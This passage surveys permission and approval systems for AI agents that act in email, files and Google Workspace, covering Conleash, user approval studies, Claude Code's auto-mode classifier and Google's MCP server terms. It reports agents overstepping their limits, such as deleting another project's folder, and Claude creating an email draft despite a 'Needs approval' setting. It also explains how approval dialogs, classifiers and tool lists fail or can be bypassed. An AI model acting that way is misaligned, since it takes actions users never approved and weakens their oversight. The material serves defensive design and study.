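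Someone also has to decide when to allow relaxing a label, which security engineers call declassification. A price quoted to a client comes from internal calculations, so a strict rule would block every quotation. For standard products, the company could supply a trusted program that calculates the price and releases only the result. Other cases depend on the circumstances, so Kolluri and colleagues deliberately gave Prudentia no general way to declassify data. If its rules don't allow a reply, it has to ask the user about that message.

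## Conleash and the choice put to the user

Like Prudentia, many commercial agents ask the user to approve actions. When the agent proposes an action, its software shows the action to Alice and lets her decide, so the software doesn't have to guess from her request what she would allow. By the time she decides, she may know things she didn't when she typed the request, such as who has written to her.

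### What "always allow" permits

Approval dialogs commonly offer "allow once" and "always allow". Suppose the agent wants to email Bob a financial report, and Alice chooses "always allow" for `send_email`. As Li and colleagues explain in *Options, Not Clicks*, programs that use MCP typically attach this answer to the name of the tool. The agent can then send the report to a competitor, attach the salary file or write to Bob forty times without further approval. Alice's answer about one email gives the agent roughly the same power as Google's `gmail.send` scope.

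"Allow once" avoids this, but she has to answer again for every message. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve one in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and could use Gmail there without asking.

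### The options Conleash offers

Conleash, a system built by Li and colleagues, sits between the agent and its MCP tools. It describes each call by a boundary with four parts: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. One boundary lies inside another, written φ ⊑ φ′, if each part of φ lies inside the corresponding part of φ′. For example, a file lies inside its folder, and permission to read lies inside permission to read and write.

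Li and colleagues arrange the boundaries in a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest one below both. Here is a small lattice for emailing the report, with two choices of file and two of recipient.

```
          any file in the folder, anyone at the company
              /                               \
this file, anyone at the company    any file in the folder, only Bob
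              \                               /
                     this file, only Bob
```

Each boundary permits everything in the boundaries below it. If Alice chooses "this file, anyone at the company", the agent can also send the report to Tom without asking. It has to ask again before sending Tom another file from the folder or sending the report to a client. The two boundaries in the middle are incomparable, like many of the minimal grants in Microsoft's tables, so Alice has to decide whether to be flexible about files or about recipients.

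Conleash handles a call in four steps.

1. A language model translates the call into a boundary.
2. A solver checks the boundary against the user's bans and refuses the call if it breaks one.
3. If an earlier approval covers the whole boundary, the call runs.
4. Otherwise, Conleash asks. It offers the exact call and a few wider versions, such as the file's folder or the folder above that, and saves a lasting answer as a rule.

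When a broad rule and a narrower one both cover a call, Conleash applies the narrower one. If the closest rules disagree and neither is narrower, Conleash asks the user.

Users write the bans in ordinary language, for example "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". Later approvals can't override them. Because the bans are kept outside the agent's model, they can't be lost during a long session, as Summer Yue's instruction to wait was. Conleash also tracks sensitive data between calls, so if the agent compresses a confidential file and tries to email the archive, the archive still counts as sensitive.

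The policy language lacks some things an office would need. It can't express time limits, so Alice can't allow something just for today. It also couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", because it has no general way to distinguish a company's own addresses from others. A user can name the domain instead, as in "only send emails to @acme.com addresses".

### How well Conleash worked

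Li and colleagues first tested Conleash on 984 sequences of tool calls, with 3,538 steps in total. A language model wrote the sequences from the descriptions of 13 real MCP servers, and the researchers reviewed them. Conleash let 98.3% of the permitted calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the permissions. However, the researchers determined the right answers by simulating Conleash's own procedure, so the test shows that the program applies its definition of a boundary reliably but doesn't show whether that definition matches what users want.

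They also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 calls, 291 crossed a boundary by the same definition, and Conleash detected 278 of these (95.5%). "Always allow" detected none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. Conleash would have paused the deletion and prompted the user. But about one call in five crossed a boundary, so even a perfect checker would have interrupted these developers about six times a session.

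The solver takes only 8.2 milliseconds per call, but the model takes 4.69 seconds to translate the call into a boundary. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing translations in advance would remove most of this delay.

In the user study, 16 people each did three tasks with Conleash and three with an ordinary dialog. One task was to send a project update to a client company, but the agent then also tried to email confidential revenue figures to two outsiders. Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with the ordinary dialog. The lasting permissions in Conleash were narrower, and they let 41.9% of calls run without a question. Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

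Three more tasks with a live agent tested the bans that participants wrote. Conleash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

These results suggest that people will commit to a choice if the options are narrow enough. But the main comparison was of the kinds of permission people chose, and a narrow boundary helps only if the user refuses when the agent asks to cross it.

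### Whether people refuse

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured refusals among 113 people who don't work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided whether to allow each action, and a second decided only on those a model passed on. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, including spending money and deleting things.

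| Group | Questions during the day | Extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passed on some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group that set rules blocked the least, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask". Participants in this group had manually approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead. The comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited additional people for this group only. But even participants who saw every action approved 40% of the extra ones.

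Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Everyone in the rules group who saw the request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it. A real traveller might welcome that call, so it could be something users meant to allow. It is harder to explain why 17 of the 23 people asked let the assistant read private messages. A "yes" in a dialog doesn't show whether the user wants the action or just assumes that the agent needs it.

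People also stop reading the prompts carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, but that doesn't explain the decline within a session.

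Reviewers of agents' code show a similar change over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews and found that as they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

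Some approval prompts give users little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of accidents with files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

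### Predicting the user's answer

Software could reduce the number of questions by learning how a user usually answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people whether they would let an assistant share particular data in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. A language model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones, aided by a second program that found people with similar preferences.

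The system's predictions were right 85.1% of the time. When it made only the predictions it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those covered just 25.9% of cases. These figures are less impressive given that about 69% of the recorded answers were permissions, so a program that always predicted permission would have been right that often. With no history for a user, the system was right 66.9% of the time. Even with a full history, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused.

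Wu and colleagues tested only "always" and "never" answers. They left out one-time decisions, which probably depend most on the circumstances and would be the hardest to predict.

Past answers can also be a poor guide to what people want. When the assistant wrongly presented data as necessary, participants agreed to share it about 78% of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A system trained on Alice's approvals might learn to allow requests that she approved only because she was too tired to read them.

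### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing if the agent writes the description in the dialog. An agent under an attacker's control can describe a harmless command and run a different one. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the missing protection "consent integrity," which has four conditions.

1. Trusted software outside the agent writes the description, based on the action itself.
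2. The description includes everything that matters for security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can't alter the dialog or answer it.
4. Only the action that the user approved can run under that approval.

For the last condition, Weng's prototype computes a digest of the approved action and runs an action only if its digest matches. The prototype assumes the third condition instead of enforcing it, and also assumes that the agent can't act without going through the checker.

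Describing commands accurately proved difficult. Of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs, the prototype let 10.0% through without a warning. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, each of which would require a prompt. More accurate dialogs could therefore worsen users' fatigue. Email should be easier to describe, since the call contains the recipient, the text and the attachments in a form Alice can read.

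The effect of a call can also change after she approves it. Suppose she approves a message to `team@work.com`, and someone adds an outside contractor to that mailing list before the message is sent. The call is identical, so its digest still matches, but the message reaches someone she didn't approve. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* names this problem stale consent and proposes a trial run to determine the effect before the user approves it.

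Such failures have already occurred in products. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other 5, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval again when the agent's change takes effect.

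### Letting a model approve

Anthropic concluded from its users' behaviour that a model should answer most of the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides whether a call may run. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version started in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps, so the change now affects office work as well as programming.

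Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. An instruction in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. If the classifier refuses a call, the agent can try another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user.

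In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and it did just as well late in a session. In an earlier test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. It did worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

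The main objection to such a classifier is that users can't predict what it will allow. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this behaviour off except by removing the tool.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the classifiers in three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files. Claude Code's classifier judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying, for example, whose files the agent could delete, and had the classifiers judge the same actions again.

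| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Most of the errors came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The missing information also explains much of the contrast with Anthropic's 89%, which concerned commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted.

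Anthropic could answer that a tired person is unpredictable too, and its experiment supports this. For obviously destructive commands, a classifier seems better than a user who has already answered fifty prompts. But if Alice has never said whether she minds a client seeing a draft price, a classifier can't work it out. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

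### Which harms a prompt can stop

A prompt works best when it shows everything that makes the action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. An agent could copy the salary file into a project folder and later share that folder with a client. Alice might reasonably approve each step if she saw only that step.

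| Harm | Could a prompt stop it? |
|---|---|
| A reply goes to the wrong Bob | Yes, if it shows the full address |
| A reply promises a client a lower price | Only if Alice reads the text |
| The agent shares a folder that now contains the salary file | Only if it shows where the folder's contents came from |
| The browser leaks data while displaying an answer, as in EchoLeak | No, because the agent makes no tool call |
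| An urgent message gets no reply | No, because the agent proposes nothing |

Users might consider requests more carefully if they got fewer, larger ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may reject a plan because it is bad rather than unsafe. Wang and colleagues designed an authorization graph that lets a user approve a fixed group of related actions together, with some details shared and others specific to each action. Alice's agent could show her five draft replies on one screen, each with its recipient, but none of the five urgent messages would get an answer until she looked at the screen.

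## Google's managed access for agents and accounts of their own

At first, Google's own connection between agents and Gmail worked in much the same way. The agent could leave drafts in Alice's mailbox, but she had to send them herself. On 24 November 2026, Google announced that from 1 February 2027, agents may work in Gmail, Drive and the other Google Workspace services only through MCP servers that Google runs or through Google's command-line tool.

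### Which programs count as agents

Until now, agents have called the same programming interfaces as any other app. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes those interfaces as designed for "deterministic app calls", which a programmer lays out in advance. The new MCP servers and command-line tool are for agents that choose their steps as they go. The servers cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks, and the command-line tool is for agents that run in a terminal, for example on a developer's own machine.

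| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | Google opens the MCP servers to developers as a preview |
| 24 November 2026 | The servers and the command-line tool become generally available |
| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use one or the other |
| 1 April 2027 | Google starts charging heavy users |

The obligation is part of Google's contract with developers. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes the main clause, which covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" or by a service that uses an AI model. This probably covers even a private script that passes one person's inbox to a model. A nightly backup or a fixed script without a model may keep using the ordinary interfaces. Google therefore treats a program differently when its code no longer sets the limits on what it does.

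Developers declare which of their own programs are agents. A program that uses OAuth requests tokens under a client ID, and an agent's developer has to select "Use this client for an AI-powered agent" for that ID. If a program acts for signed-in users and lacks this setting, Google rejects its calls to the MCP servers. A product that combines an agent with ordinary features needs a separate ID for the agent, which should also help administrators tell the two apart in the logs.

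A developer who leaves the box unticked can't use the MCP servers, but could keep calling the ordinary interfaces undetected. The terms forbid this, and Google can cut off the program or suspend the account. Agents that call the interfaces openly won't be blocked either, at least at first. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers to Reach Gmail* that Google will hold them to its lowest usage tier, whatever plan they are on. The February rule therefore depends more on developers' honesty and Google's ability to detect violations than on a technical barrier.

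### How a tool list narrows a scope

In August 2026, Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools that let an agent search and read threads, create a draft, list drafts and labels, and add or remove labels. None could send a message. Yet Google told developers to request the `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` scopes, and `gmail.compose` permits sending.

At the November launch, according to Smith, the server could also move messages to the trash and mark them as spam. Tools for sending, replying, forwarding and changing an existing draft required "partner access", which Google gave only to selected companies. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* had reported in August that Anthropic's Claude could already write and send Gmail messages without asking for permission.

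Here is what an agent with those two scopes could do by each route at launch.

| Action | Direct calls to Gmail | Public MCP server | MCP server with partner access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a thread | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create a draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change a draft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send a message | Yes | No | Yes |

Let *L* be the set of operations that the server offers to a particular client. An agent with grant *F* that works only through the server can perform the operations in A(*F*) ∩ *L*, which may be far fewer than those in A(*F*). Two agents with the same grant can therefore have different powers. Alice's consent screen describes the scopes, so it would look the same for both. A calculation based on the published scope tables, like Xu's or MiniScope's, would also give the same result for both. To know what an agent can do, Alice's administrator now needs its tool list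 as well as its scopes.

The public server's list was an improvement for Alice because it let an agent draft emails but not send them, a limit no Gmail scope can set. The labelling tools also let an agent mark the messages it has dealt with, so it doesn't need a separate record to avoid answering one twice.

However, the limit applies only to that route. The token still carries `gmail.compose`, so Gmail would accept a direct call that uses it to send the draft. If the agent's software withholds the token from the model and lets the model use only the server's tools, the model can't make that call. An agent that can run programs on the machine where the token is stored might be able to.

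The list can also grow after Alice has agreed to it. On 27 November, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the documentation now included tools for sending, replying, forwarding and four other mailbox operations. Kowalski's advice on scopes and the free quota suggests that the tools are meant for ordinary developers too. But the documentation doesn't prove that everyone has access, because Google's quota page had already mentioned the sending tools while reserving them for partners.

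Google presents such changes as an advantage because agents that look up the available tools at runtime get improvements automatically. But suppose Alice connected an agent when it could only write drafts. If a new sending tool accepts a scope the agent already holds, the agent could start sending mail without her seeing another consent screen. Shane Mac's old Slack permission similarly became more dangerous when he linked his bank account.

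### Confirmations and administrators' controls

Google's servers sit between the agent and the mailbox, so they can pause a call to get input from a person. They do this for actions that Google considers sensitive, using an MCP feature called form elicitation. The server returns a form, and the agent's software shows it to the user and sends back the answer. Sending mail is an obvious candidate for this, and Kowalski mentions approval when discussing the new sending tools.

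The server that will carry out the call also sends the form, so a misled model should have less chance to describe one action and perform another. But the agent's software displays the form and returns the answer, so Google has to rely on that software to ask a person rather than answer automatically.

Some programs use a service account, which can act as any user an administrator has authorised it to represent. These accounts can't be given the agent setting, so the administrator's delegation settings determine what they can reach. Google's servers still return a confirmation form when such a program tries something sensitive, although there may be nobody there to complete it. A company that wants its agent to answer mail at night would need someone on duty to confirm the replies, or they would have to wait until morning.

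Administrators can also review logs of how programs connect to the servers. In *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, Thota and Calder (2026) announced an Agent Gateway alongside the servers, meant to apply the same security controls to agents across Workspace and Google's cloud. These controls can help a company find an agent and shut it off, but they are less useful for stating Alice's limits. An ordinary MCP client is configured with only the server's address and the OAuth credentials, so there is no field in which she could write "colleagues only".

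Google also warns users about prompt injection. It advises them not to ask an agent to process emails from unverified sources, and to review everything the agent does. Alice can hardly follow the first piece of advice, since an urgent message may come from a client she has never met. Google's August instructions also required developers to screen the model's input and output for attacks, with Google's filter or another one.

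A Gmail server without a sending tool makes it harder for an attacker to get data out. But Alice may connect other servers to the same agent. According to Smith, the Calendar server can create events and the Chat server can send messages. If the agent can invite an outsider to a meeting, an attacker could use a malicious email to make it put confidential text in the invitation.

### Google's reasons and the objections

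Google defends the change mainly on security grounds, citing the confirmations, logs and administrators' controls. There is a good argument for making the servers compulsory, because a gateway like AgentCap's provides little protection if the agent can bypass it. Google controls both the servers and the mailboxes behind them, so it could eventually close the other routes.

Many customers and developers were still unhappy. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported complaints that the new controls could make it harder to build agents that use business data. One complaint was about missing functions. At launch, an agent on the public server could not revise a draft after Alice commented on it. It had to write a second draft and leave the first in her mailbox. On Drive, an agent could create a report but not move it to the right folder or share it with her team.

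Some of these gaps plausibly improve security. Sharing a file is one of the easiest ways to leak it, and an agent that can't change drafts can't alter one that Alice has already checked. But no independent developer, however careful, could use the missing functions through the public server, while partners could use at least the mail functions.

Cost is another complaint. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests from 1 April. An agent making 200 requests on each of 20 working days would make 4,000 requests a month, costing $0.40 to $2.00 per user. A company with 100,000 such users would pay $40,000 to $200,000 a month. According to gabrielanhaia (2026), in *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1*, charges for paid use start with the first call.

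Google's *New* (2026) announced the preview in May. The company expected fewer than 1% of active Workspace developers to outgrow the standard tiers, so most may never pay. Charging per request could discourage agents from reading far more than they need, although one cheap request can still expose a whole contract.

The most serious objection is that Google competes with the companies it is regulating. In October, *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026) introduced Google's Gemini agent, which works inside Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar. Outside developers must now use Google's servers, accept its tool list and, if they grow large enough, pay its charges. The new terms also forbid them from using Workspace data to build a competing product.

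Google could reasonably reserve risky tools for companies whose security it has examined. But Smith notes that Google hasn't said who qualifies as a partner, so outsiders can't tell whether partners have safer products or just better business relations with Google. The ban on competing products is harder to defend as a security measure, because a rival calendar isn't necessarily more dangerous than any other app. Parekh sees the announcement as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid, so the terms may well change.

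### Mail the agent has already copied

If Alice disconnects an agent, its token stops working, but any mail the agent has already copied remains on its maker's servers, outside OAuth's control. An agent that remembers earlier work may also keep embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and make it searchable.

Google's new terms address this gap. Smith reports that a developer may process Workspace data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks" and must delete it when the user disconnects. Google can also set a 30-day limit on keeping certain derived data, which covers embeddings, memory indexes, user profiles and maps of an organisation that the agent has built from Workspace data. TrustList's *Google Workspace will make AI agents use its MCP servers* also reports the 30-day limit. Developers may not train or evaluate models on the data.

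The first of these rules limits the purpose of processing, which no Gmail scope can do. Gmail checks a scope on every call, but Google can't see what happens in a developer's database. It would have to learn of a violation from an audit, a complaint or a leak, and by then the developer might have used the data for months. The rule still gives Google grounds to act, and developers who want to keep their access have a strong reason to comply.

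The 30-day limit may also force an assistant to keep access that it would otherwise need only once. Suppose Alice wants an assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts. If its maker has to discard the index every month, the assistant will need continuing access to the archive to reread the contracts and rebuild the index.

### Giving the agent an account

Google's MCP servers give an agent the permissions of the user who connects it. A company can instead give the agent its own account and mailbox, for example `assistant@work.com`.

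With this arrangement, Alice could forward five urgent messages to the assistant and ask it to answer them. It would never see the message from her doctor, because she hasn't forwarded it. The mail server would enforce this limit without needing a definition of "urgent". But Alice would have to sort her mail first, which was half of the job she wanted to hand over. If the company lets the assistant read her whole mailbox to save her that work, the assistant regains most of its excess authority.

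| Question | Does a separate account settle it? |
|---|---|
| Which actions did the agent take? | Yes, if nobody else uses the account |
| Can the company stop the agent without locking Alice out? | Yes |
| Can the agent start without all of Alice's access? | Yes, because a new account has only the access someone gives it |
| Whom may the agent write to? | Only in part |
| Why is it sending this message? | No |
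| What may the message contain? | No |

A separate account partly solves the problem of limiting recipients, because the company can write a rule that applies only to the agent. It could stop `assistant@work.com` from writing to outside addresses while Alice continues to email her clients. But the rule still couldn't distinguish colleagues who are waiting for an answer from everyone else in the company.

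A separate account also creates a problem when several people share the agent. Suppose it works for both Alice and Tom and can read both mailboxes. Tom could ask it to summarise Alice's correspondence with the personnel office, which he has no permission to read. The agent would be a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing records. To prevent this, the service has to check the permissions of both the agent and the person it is working for. If A(*agent*) is the set of actions the agent may take and A(*Tom*) is the set Tom may take, a request from Tom should allow only the actions in both sets, A(*agent*) ∩ A(*Tom*).

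Anyone who learns the assistant's address can write to it. A stranger's instruction would arrive in the same inbox as Alice's requests, so the assistant needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Checking the sender would help, but not with forwarded messages, as in the example of the manager and the supplier.

### Microsoft's case for existing controls

In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft argues that companies can control much of this with the identity and role systems they already have. It advises a company to treat each agent as a "first-class principal", which means giving it an identity of its own, as it would an employee. Someone in the company should own that identity, write down what the agent is for and be responsible when something goes wrong.

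The agent should then get roles based on small tasks, such as summarising labelled documents or creating a draft ticket, and a list of approved tools. Microsoft recommends limiting each role by resource (such as one site), by data (such as documents with a certain label) and by operation. A role for reading should be separate from one for making changes, and actions such as deleting or exporting data should need further approval.

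Microsoft suggests that an agent keep the same identity for every job, with few permissions, and get extra permissions only while it needs them. For example, Alice's assistant might normally have permission only to read. It would receive permission to send when she starts the morning's task and lose it when the task ends. This doesn't restrict what the agent sends during the task, but it leaves an attacker less time to exploit the permission.

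The guidance describes how companies lose control of an agent's access. A team gives its agent a broad read role because it is quick and the job seems harmless. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds an even broader role and never reviews the result. A separate identity makes the excess access easier to find, but somebody still has to look for it. Microsoft also warns that access to mail, files, tickets and code may seem safe in each system but be dangerous in combination, as it was for Shane Mac.

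Microsoft wants logs to show which agent acted, for which user, under which role, and what it changed. Each record should link the agent's request to the resulting action in the other system. A log of only the model's answers would not help an investigator, because it would leave out the tool calls. Companies should also practise disabling an agent, including cancelling its existing tokens, before an emergency.

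This is a persuasive answer to accidents like Kiro's. A separate role without permission to delete live environments would have prevented that accident without a new policy language or a second model. Many companies could probably prevent more harm by removing old administrator roles than by installing one of the research systems.

The advice is harder to follow in Microsoft's own mail service. A role limited to drafting replies would fit Microsoft's advice, but the permission it needs, `Mail.ReadWrite`, also lets the agent delete Alice's mail. The company would have to add the missing limit with a tool list, as Google did. Temporary permissions are also hard to manage because Exchange Online applies changes after a delay. Alice might answer the urgent messages herself before the assistant received permission to send.
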